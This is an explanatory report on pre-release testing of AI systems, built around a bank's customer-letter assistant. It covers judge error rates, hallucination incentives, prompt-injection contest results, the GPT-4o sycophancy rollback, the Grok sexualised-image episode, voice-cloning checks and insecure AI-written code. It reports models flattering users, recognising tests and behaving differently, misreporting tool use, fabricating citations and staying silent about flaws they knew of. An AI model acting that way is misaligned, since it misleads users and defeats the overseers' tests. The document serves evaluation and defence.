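The judge flags 1.09% of outputs, eleven times the true failure rate, and only 900 of its 10,890 flags (8%) are correct. Although the judge is 99% accurate on good outputs, these outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1, so its 1% error rate on them produces far more flags than the real failures do. The same arithmetic applies to flags in live monitoring and to watermark detectors.

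If the bank knows both error rates, it can work backwards. With p for the true rate, the flagged rate is

flagged rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001, the true 0.1%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to automated judges and estimates both error rates from a calibration set of outputs whose correct verdicts are already known.

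The correction is unreliable when failures are rare. If the judge's real specificity is 0.991 and the bank uses 0.99, the formula gives a negative failure rate. A calibration set of 1,000 good outputs estimates specificity only to within about 0.3 percentage points, which is three times the rate the bank is trying to measure. A weak judge magnifies any error, because the formula divides it by sensitivity + specificity − 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the resulting bias can be severe when this divisor is small and the calibration set doesn't match the outputs under test.

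For rare failures, the bank would do better to have staff read everything the judge flags. In a test of 3,000 outputs, that is about 33 letters, of which about three will be real failures. Dividing the number of confirmed failures by the judge's sensitivity then allows for those it missed. This calculation doesn't require the judge's specificity, but the bank still needs to measure sensitivity on a collection of known bad letters. If staff confirm no failures, the bank can use the rule of three and divide the resulting bound by the sensitivity, 0.9.

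### Do training and scoring reward guessing?

The bank also has to decide how to score "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual practice of giving it no credit helps to explain why models state falsehoods so confidently.

Their theorem concerns base models, which have learned only to predict text. It turns the model into a classifier by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. The classifier then faces an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. With V for the number of valid statements, the result is

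error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − V/E − δ

So a model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones must also generate false ones. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is small. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how often the model's statements exceed the 1/E threshold and how often the training text does. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero.

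A companion result covers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The result builds on Kalai and Vempala's earlier *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover prompts or the option of abstaining.

The theorem assumes error-free training data, which makes it stronger, since real data should only add mistakes. It also assumes that the model is calibrated, but a developer can give up calibration. For example, a program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* explains this in the same way for general readers.

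"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that later training doesn't eliminate hallucinations because benchmarks reward guessing. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess can't lower the score. Of ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit. The paper proposes stating in each question a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that guessing raises a model's expected score only if it is more than t confident. At t = 75%, the penalty is 3 points.

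Suppose one assistant answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly, while another gets 65 right and 5 wrong and declines to answer 30. The first has higher accuracy, but with a penalty of three points per wrong answer it scores −20 and the second scores 50. The penalized scores are much closer to how a bank would judge the two assistants if each wrong answer misinformed a customer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report a similar reversal between two OpenAI models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*. They also had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy for all four, so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason to leave the safeguard out.

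One objection to abstaining is that it can make a system less useful. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, a system that never errs may have to restrict its answers sharply. This limit applies to any program, but the result does not estimate how often a real assistant would have to abstain.

A more serious question is whether scoring causes the guessing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, which fits the argument but does not prove it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested the idea more directly, using 900 questions on law, science and medicine and twelve open models at different stages of training. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after further training,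 and asking for sources made the trained models much worse. But the rise was not steepest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, as Naboulsi had predicted it would be. The models may instead have been following an instruction to supply citations. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that changes the reward during training, which Naboulsi did not run.

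## Pre-release tests of text systems

Before the assistant writes to any customer, the bank has to decide which letters to test, what counts as a failure and which result would stop the launch. It should set the limit for stopping the launch before anyone sees a score, because a limit chosen afterwards tends to be one the assistant has already met. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) similarly advise developers to draw on thresholds, a list of foreseeable misuses and red teaming each time they decide whether to go ahead.

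### One release test, from harm to decision

The bank starts by identifying possible harms and the people involved. In the first, a customer who has lost her job asks to skip July's payment. The assistant tells her she may, although the bank's rules forbid it, and she is charged a late fee. In the second, a fraudster poses as a customer to learn someone else's balance. The bank needs a separate test for each because false promises are accidental and fraud is deliberate.

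For the false promises, the claim might be that from June to August no more than one in 1,000 replies to questions about missed payments will offer relief that the bank's rules forbid. The claim also names the model version and the instructions the bank tested.

The test cases for this claim should come from expected use. A random draw from last year's customer letters will include some that omit the account number or ask three questions in one paragraph, which test writers rarely think to invent. Some important letters, such as a widow's question about her late husband's loan, are too rare for a random draw to pick up reliably. The bank can add more of these, but should report their results separately so that they don't distort the overall rate. To test for the fraud, the bank hires testers and lets them try whatever an outsider could.

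Next, the testers have to get the model's best performance, because a badly set-up model can look safe when it is only incompetent. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) found an example in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*. Gemma-7B gave few unsafe answers when it had documents to work from, but it refused 22% of harmless questions and answered fewer than half of them correctly. If the bank's testers fail to extract a balance from an early, clumsy version of the assistant, they have learned little about the finished one. They need the assistant's final instructions, several attempts at each attack and time to improve the attacks that nearly work.

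Staff then score the letters, using an automated judge to reduce the number they need to read. By the rule of three, the bank needs 3,000 letters without a false promise to support a limit of one in 1,000. If staff find two false promises in the 3,000 letters, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.21%, twice the limit, so the bank can't release the assistant on this evidence.

The bank looks at the two letters instead. Both mention a hardship scheme that closed in March, which the assistant found in an old policy document. The bank removes the document, draws 3,000 new cases and tests the assistant again. If the assistant fails a second time, the bank can stop the project or release a more modest tool, such as one that drafts letters for staff to approve.

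### Testing the model and testing the application

The developer's tests couldn't have found that fault, because the old policy was in the bank's files. The assistant combines the bought-in model, the bank's instructions, a search tool that retrieves documents for each question, and filters that block some inputs and outputs. Engineers call the use of retrieved documents retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It usually makes answers more accurate, but not necessarily safer.

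An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Eight of the models behaved very differently with the paragraphs, mostly for the worse. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without the paragraphs and 9.2% with them, and in most of those cases the paragraphs were harmless. In one example, a model turned a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. An and colleagues suspect that safety training on questions alone doesn't carry over well to summarising documents.

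Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated the possible causes in *RAG-Safety-Bench* by giving five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents containing the answer, documents on the same subject without the answer, and random harmless documents. Every model gave unsafe answers most often when the documents contained the answer and least often when the documents were random. Documents on the same subject without the answer made Qwen-2.5-7B clearly less safe and Phi-4 slightly less safe, but did not make the other three less safe. The earlier finding about harmless documents therefore holds for only some models, and the bank has to test its own model with its own files. Those files may well include a fraud manual that explains how thieves get past identity checks. The manual is useful to staff, but the assistant should not have access to it.

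Filters need testing too. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose filters on conversations that red-teamers at Bloomberg had produced, and the filters missed most of the risks specific to finance. This isn't very surprising, because such filters screen for things like abuse and weapons, not for a fee left out of a letter. Gehrmann and colleagues also note that one well-known safety benchmark accepts financial advice if it comes with a disclaimer, which may not satisfy the rules for a regulated firm. The paper's list of risks covers investment firms and their suppliers, so a retail bank would have to write its own.

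### What attackers achieved in two contests

Gray Swan AI, a security company, runs public contests in which people attack AI agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in spring 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the stated policies of 44 simulated deployments, and over 60,000 attempts (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. The paper reports a higher average success rate, 12.7%, because it calculates the rate per user session.

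Indirect attacks, which hide instructions in material that the model reads while doing a job for someone else, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests. The letter-writing assistant is exposed to both, since a customer can write to it and attach a document.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* on a later contest that allowed only indirect attacks and defined success more strictly. In most scenarios the attacker had to trigger a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the model's final reply. This is a realistic worry for a bank whose staff read only the finished letter. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several developers helped design the contest and had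 their own models in it, though participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

These rates don't predict how often attacks on the bank would succeed. The participants could read the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A stranger writing to the bank would have neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound, but only for attacks that get a single turn. An attacker who can write again after seeing a reply may do better. A rate of 0.5% is also less reassuring when an attacker can easily make many attempts. Participants successfully attacked Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

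In the contest, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. If a bank tests a strong model with published attacks written for a weak one, it will probably get a clean result, but that result is little evidence that the model can resist other attacks.

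### Errors that nobody provoked

Most of the bank's wrong letters will not be caused by an attacker. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* describes a large test of ordinary answers about news, in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU, the broadcasters' union that coordinated the work, reported at least one significant problem in 45% of answers (EBU, 2025). Sourcing was seriously deficient in 31%, and 20% had major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information.

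The last figure is the most relevant to a bank, which cares less about whether a letter credits its sources. All four products were already on the market, so any release tests their makers ran had not prevented errors like these. The judges had a stake in the results, because the assistants compete with broadcasters for readers and use their work. The products have changed a good deal since 2025 and were already improving then. In the BBC's own part of the test, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% in an earlier round to 37%, according to the full report by EBU and BBC.

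There is less evidence on personal finance. MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?* reports that the British consumer group Which? asked six AI tools common money questions and found "inaccurate, unclear and risky advice".

### From test to decision in a system card

Developers publish some of their release tests in system cards, which are reports that accompany a new model. According to the card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, OpenAI treated the model as having "High" capability in biology. That level requires extra safeguards, so OpenAI released the model with those it already used for GPT-5. It judged that the model did not reach the "High" level in its ability to improve AI systems.

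The card also gives scores for how the model handles forbidden requests in ordinary chat, with OpenAI's caveat that it doesn't believe they reflect the real-world risk of a coding model. A buyer who copied the scores into an assurance case without that caveat would be misusing them. OpenAI similarly warns in the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that the error rates don't represent average use, because it built the test prompts from cases that its existing models handled badly.

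In a study at OpenAI, tests with hard prompts did about as well as chance at predicting whether a new model would behave better or worse than the last one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues examined several kinds of forbidden content. They looked at 13 cases in which the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The hard prompts had predicted the direction of the change in seven of them.

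### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's account of how the update got through pre-release testing.

At the time, OpenAI put updates through four kinds of check. Fixed sets of questions measured mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff talked to the model, which OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Finally, a small number of users received the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

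The fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off". Some were mainly worried about tone and style. Nobody had asked the testers to look for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI had no release test for it either, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while and the company's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI weighed the good results against the concerns of a few experts and decided to launch.

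OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described uncritical praise for virtually any idea and even support for delusions. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

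OpenAI at first attributed the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but combined badly. One change was to reinforcement learning, in which a developer scores a model's replies and adjusts the model towards those that score well. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scoring, and users sometimes favour replies that agree with them. The A/B test, the last check before release, relied partly on the same ratings, so a flattering model could do well in both training and testing. A bank could repeat the mistake by judging its assistant on customer ratings, since customers may give the highest ratings to a letter that wrongly excuses them from July's payment.

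After the rollback, OpenAI started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is indirect or comes from testers' impressions. It planned to run an early trial for volunteers, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its fixed tests and A/B tests, and announce changes and known limitations more fully.

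The new tests deal with a failure that OpenAI already knows about. Letting testers' impressions block a launch could do more good, because it might also catch a fault that nobody has identified yet. But this commitment is hard for an outsider to check and easy to forget when the numbers look good. The bank could make its own commitment firmer by deciding beforehand to delay the launch if two of its five testers object, until someone has explained why they did.

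### When a model recognises the test

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, but even a test of the right behaviour can mislead if the model recognises the test and changes its behaviour. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can search that reasoning for remarks about being tested. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that in 48% of samples GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a training run in which awareness of being tested rose from 2% in an early version of the model to 20.6% in a late one. According to a forum post by Ivanov that quotes Anthropic's system card, Apollo gave such awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6.

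Models sometimes behave differently when they are aware of being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models.

It is hard to tell whether models are recognising tests more often. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of Apollo's samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may just mention them less often.

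Williams and colleagues measured this more directly by showing GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 99% to 100% of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the real ones. The clues were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions. A bank that tests its assistant on 3,000 tidy, invented customer letters may be giving it the same kind of clue.

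The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* discusses three remedies: making tests resemble real use, keeping information about tests out of training, and suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested. The bank doesn't train the model, so in practice it can use only the first.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a pre-release test built on that first remedy. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use and removes identifying details. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then look for new kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and count instances of the known kinds to forecast how often they will occur after release. Once the model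 is released, OpenAI repeats the count on real traffic to check the forecast.

Williams and colleagues replayed conversations to forecast rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, using about 1.3 million conversations from four models of the GPT-5 series. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. Replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for hard prompts. Half of the forecast rates were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rates.

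The results look less impressive when compared with simply assuming that a new model will misbehave at the same rate as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replays were closer to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories and no more accurate on average. They were closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed a lot. Those are the categories where a forecast is useful, but nobody knows in advance which ones they will be.

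The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with its web-browsing tool and presents this to the user as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute the error to differences between the replay set-up and the live product, and say they have since corrected the main suspected one. They fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, but used a version of the method updated after GPT-5.4 came out, so the test was fair though not quite the same as a prediction made before launch. A replay of GPT-5.1, the model in which calculator hacking first appeared, would have revealed the problem before release.

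Replays might also have caught GPT-4o's flattery, which appeared in ordinary conversations, if someone had told the graders to count flattery as a fault. But OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Each replay covers a single reply, so it leaves out the user's reaction to that reply. Old conversations also contain no examples of people using new features.

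The bank can do the same with last year's letters. These are an imperfect guide, since the customers who wrote them expected a person to answer, but real messages seem to be useful even from a different setting. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data.

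### What the bank can claim afterwards

One bad letter shows that the bank's system can fail, however contrived the request that produced it. To state a failure rate, the bank also has to give the test conditions. For example, it could report that staff found no false promises in 3,000 replies to last year's questions about missed payments, so the rate is probably below 0.1% for those questions with the named model version, instructions and document collection. If the developer later updates the model, that estimate applies only to the system as it was before the update.

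No amount of testing can show that the bank's assistant never makes a false promise, or that nobody can extract another customer's balance from it. The bank can support the claim about balances only by blocking the assistant's access to other customers' balances, as with changes to interest rates.

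## Pre-release tests of image, audio and code models

Pre-release tests of image, audio and code models follow the same steps as tests of text models, from naming a harm to making a decision, but testers learn much less from the words. "Put her in a bikini" is a harmless sentence, but whether an image model should comply depends on who is in the attached photograph, how old she is and whether she agreed. A phone call's transcript can be faultless even when the call imitates someone's voice without permission. A program can do everything its user asked for and still let strangers read the customer database.

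### Pictures of real people

To test whether a model will make sexual images of real people, testers upload photographs of consenting adult volunteers, ask the model to undress the people in them, and count how often it complies. Staff can score the results with help from a classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories such as nudity or swimwear. Neither staff nor a classifier can tell from a picture whether the person consented, so testers must decide beforehand to count any undressing as a failure, as if the volunteer had not consented.

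Raters can spot a generated image's likeness to a real person only if they know that person's face. A bank might ask for a leaflet picture of a friendly older man and get one that resembles a particular actor, who could object that he never endorsed its loans. Staff who don't watch films won't notice. Several raters, or software that compares faces, would catch more of these cases, but the bank still has to decide how much resemblance to allow.

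### The Grok episode

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is available inside the social network X. On 29 December 2025, X gave its users a feature for altering real photographs. According to LexisNexis, users could alter them with plain requests such as "remove her clothes".

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, later estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made in that time. With help from AI software, it classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the table that gives the percentage and the scaled-up total. The sample is large enough that chance alone would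 move the total by only about 30,000 either way.

CCDH's estimate of three million sexualised Grok images depends heavily on its definition. According to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, CCDH counted people in sexual positions, pictures with bodily fluids, and anyone in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear. Under that definition, a bank leaflet showing a family on a beach might count. CCDH also didn't assess whether the people shown had consented, and some had, such as Musk, who reposted a picture of himself in a bikini. The summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) calls all three million "deepfake images", which is more than the sample can support.

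A separate count by the New York Times found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. CCDH counted almost two million showing women, according to Newswav, so both counts come to roughly 200,000 a day.

The estimate for children is less reliable. CCDH's figure of about 23,000 corresponds to around 101 pictures in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, but mislabelling could matter more. If software wrongly flagged one in 500 of the other pictures, 40 of the 101 would be mistakes, a number that would barely affect a category of 12,995. A person needs to check every flag in a category this small.

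Several countries banned Grok, starting with Indonesia and Malaysia. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on 14 January. The changes included blocking the feature where it was illegal and prohibiting edits that put real people into revealing clothing, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. The OECD reports that some bans ended after safety measures were in place.

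Charging for the feature probably reduced how often it was used to undress strangers, but paying customers could still do so. Engadget reported that Grok's separate app could still be used to undress real people after X later restricted the feature. Release tests therefore have to cover every product that gives people access to the model. Removing pictures afterwards is also slow. In one case described in heise online's *Analyses*, a student's altered selfie was still viewable days later.

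The failure was common enough for a small test to catch. In ten pictures drawn at random from those eleven days, the chance that none is sexualised is about 1 in 36,000. Testers before the launch wouldn't have had the public's mix of requests, but they would have needed only one volunteer's photograph and two obvious requests to find the problem. The launch needed a rule that such a result would stop it. The control should block the edit itself for any photograph of a real person, because a filter that looks for alarming words will let "put her in a bikini" through.

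### Testing for child abuse imagery

A tester who gets a model to make an image of child abuse has created an illegal image, whereas one who gets a bank's assistant to make a false promise has only produced a bad letter. *Government to allow testing of AI systems* (2025), from the British charity CARE, explains that criminal liability kept developers from testing for child abuse images at all, so they were least able to test where a failure would do the most harm.

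In November 2025, the UK government added a legal defence for "authorised testers" to the Crime and Policing Bill. The Home Office minister Hanson (2025) writes in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* that the defence covers tests for child abuse material, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Greenberg reports in *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery* that both technology firms and child-safety charities can examine a tool before its release.

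The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but its provisions start on different dates. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the Act takes effect on 29 June, while the text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) shows that section 244 was in force from 29 April. A developer who wants to rely on the defence has to confirm that it is in force and that the particular tester is authorised, because a mistake could lead to a criminal charge.

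The same Act makes it an offence to deal in models optimised to produce such images, according to the UK government's May 2026 factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Dealing in these models had previously been legal. The offence is aimed at models built for abuse, while the testing defence is for ordinary models that might produce such images by accident or when users try to elicit them.

A developer without authorisation has to rely on indirect evidence. It can keep illegal images out of the training set. With legal advice, it may also be able to send forbidden requests to the filter while the image generator is switched off. That test shows how many known kinds of request the filter catches, but not what the model would generate if one got through.

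### Bias across a set of pictures

Bias is a milder problem but hard to score, because it can't be judged from a single picture. Suppose the bank asks for 200 pictures of "a customer discussing a loan". A quarter of its borrowers are over 60, so about 50 of the pictures should show someone of that age. If raters find only six, the shortfall is too large to attribute to chance.

Raters have to guess ages from faces, and they will disagree about some of them, such as a man with grey hair and smooth skin. A classifier gives consistent answers, but it may repeatedly mislabel groups that were scarce in its training data. At least two people should label each picture independently, so that the bank can see how much the result depends on the labeller.

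The bank should also decide, before it generates any pictures, whether to compare them with its present borrowers, the adults in its region or an equal share for each age group. Each comparison would give a different result for the same 200 pictures. The matching control is to have someone review each campaign as a whole before it goes to print.

### Cloned voices

Voice-cloning models use a recording of a person to produce new speech in that person's voice. A transcript doesn't show whether the speaker agreed to the cloning, so testers have to try to clone a voice without permission and see whether the product stops them.

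Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested voice cloning products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify in 2025. Its report *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to IT Brew (2025), the testers used existing audio of an employee, and ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required users to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice.

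A useful consent check has to establish that the voice belongs to the person giving consent and that this person is present. A ticked box establishes neither. Resemble AI required a live recording, but NBC News' *AI can steal your voice* reports that the testers got past this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript asked the speaker to read out a specific consent statement, so a clip from an old interview wouldn't be enough.

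IT Brew describes Descript's check, the best in the group, as easy to bypass, while NBC describes it as hard to falsify without a clone made by another service. In practice these descriptions mean much the same thing, because four of the other products would make that clone and three of those were free.

The test was small, but a single success shows that a check can fail. It didn't measure how often cloning succeeds or how good the clones were, and the companies may have changed their products since March 2025. A buyer could repeat the test in an afternoon with a willing colleague. Consumer Reports told a US Senate subcommittee that many of the services had skipped basic precautions, such as making users read out a consent script and collecting identifying information from customers who make clones. Collecting that information wouldn't stop a determined impostor, but it would help investigators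 afterwards.

A separate test, with human listeners, measures whether a cloned voice would fool people. Testers play real and cloned clips of the same speaker and ask listeners whether each is machine-generated. The real clips are needed to show how often listeners mistake real speech for a clone. If listeners catch 60 of 100 clones but also call 40 of 100 real clips fake, they are right 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Reporting only that "people spot 60% of clones" would make them sound far more capable. Listeners should also hear the clips over a phone line, which hides some of the detail that distinguishes a clone from real speech.

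Voice cloning creates risks for the bank in both its own assistant and the calls it receives. The assistant is easier to deal with, because the bank can hire one actor, sign a contract for the voice and switch off any option to upload others. Callers are harder. An executive at Pindrop, which sells fraud detection, told Axios (*AI voice-cloning scams*, 2025) that scammers were targeting call centres and that the believability of cloned voices had "fundamentally changed". Pindrop profits from that worry, but precautions cost little. The bank should add cloned voices to its test for balance fraud, and it shouldn't accept a familiar voice as proof of identity.

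Testers also need human listeners to catch ordinary speech errors. If the assistant says "fifteen pounds" and the caller hears "fifty", the transcript is correct even though the caller has been misinformed. Testers can ask listeners to write down the amount and date they heard, then compare these with what the assistant was supposed to say.

### Code that works but isn't secure

A functional test checks a program's outputs only for the inputs the program was built to handle, so the program can pass without being tested on the inputs an attacker would send.

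Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. An agent running the model Kimi-K3 rebuilt part of a Java program that imports files from an uploaded archive. The agent wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a fault with corrupt archives. The program passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests. It used the standard reader for a common file format, which creates program objects specified in the file and so gives an attacker a way in. Two other models chose the safe version of the same reader.

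BaxBench (2025) made this kind of test widely known. A model has to write 28 web applications in each of 14 programming frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. The benchmark runs functional tests on each application, then launches real attacks on those that pass. In *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), the best model was Claude 4.5 Sonnet: 81% of its applications worked, and 60% both worked and withstood the attacks. The 60% figure excludes attacks that exhaust a server's resources, because they often flagged behaviour the task had not specified.

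Even 60% is probably too high. *AutoBaxBuilder* used a model to write new attacks for the same applications, and these flagged more than twice as many insecure applications as the original attacks had. Experts checked all 71 new attacks by hand and found only one unsound. A successful attack proves that code is insecure, but code that withstands every attack tried may still have vulnerabilities, so better attacks can only lower such scores.

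| Benchmark | Tasks | Best or stated model | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, in *AutoBaxBuilder* | 28 web applications in 14 frameworks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81% | 60% |
| AutoBaxBench, new tasks from the same work | 40 web applications in 14 frameworks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 83% | 36% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities | Claude Fable 5 | 73.6–91.3% across six models | 25.1% |

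Wu and colleagues built every task around a known weakness, favoured difficult tasks and never mentioned security in the instructions, so the low score in the last row doesn't mean that three quarters of ordinary AI-written code is open to attack. Alibaba's Qwen Team took part in the work and its model helped to write the tests, but that model ranked in the middle. Other tests also found frequent security failures. In April 2026, the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* from the security company Endor Labs had a best secure score of 24%, with 84.9% for working code. Another vendor's report, *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* (2026), gives an average security pass rate of about 56%, compared with 55% in its first edition.

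Wu and colleagues added one sentence to every task, asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of GPT-5.6-Sol's code that was both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while the share that worked fell only slightly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only about one point on the same measure of working and secure code. The reminder did little to stop programs from revealing data they should withhold, a fault the models almost never avoided. This makes sense, since a model can't work out which customer details a clerk may see unless the bank specifies them in the request.

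A code model's security rate can also rise while fewer of its programs work. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) ran 28 BaxBench tasks with and without a system that supplies security requirements to the model. With the system, the secure share of working programs rose from 65% to 86%, but the number of working programs fell from 26 to 21. The number that were both working and secure therefore rose only from 17 to 18.

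The security of an agent's code can also depend on the bank's existing code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had agents fill in the same missing code in real C and C++ projects, varying only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol's code avoided the known flaw in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and 42% when it was insecure. The average difference across five models was 35 percentage points. It was about 8 points when the agents wrote separate web applications and didn't need the neighbouring code. Insecure code can mislead a coding agent much as the old policy document led the bank's assistant to promise a closed hardship scheme, so tests in an empty project can overstate how safe the agent will be in the bank's own.

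When Sun and colleagues asked three agents to review flawed code they had written, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time, yet they had seldom or never mentioned it when they handed the work over. A separate review step is therefore worthwhile, as is repairing old code before an agent copies it. Neither replaces testing the finished program with attacks, and a person should still read code that handles customers' data.

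### Invented packages

Code models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that programmers install from public registries. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) used 16 models to generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented package names.

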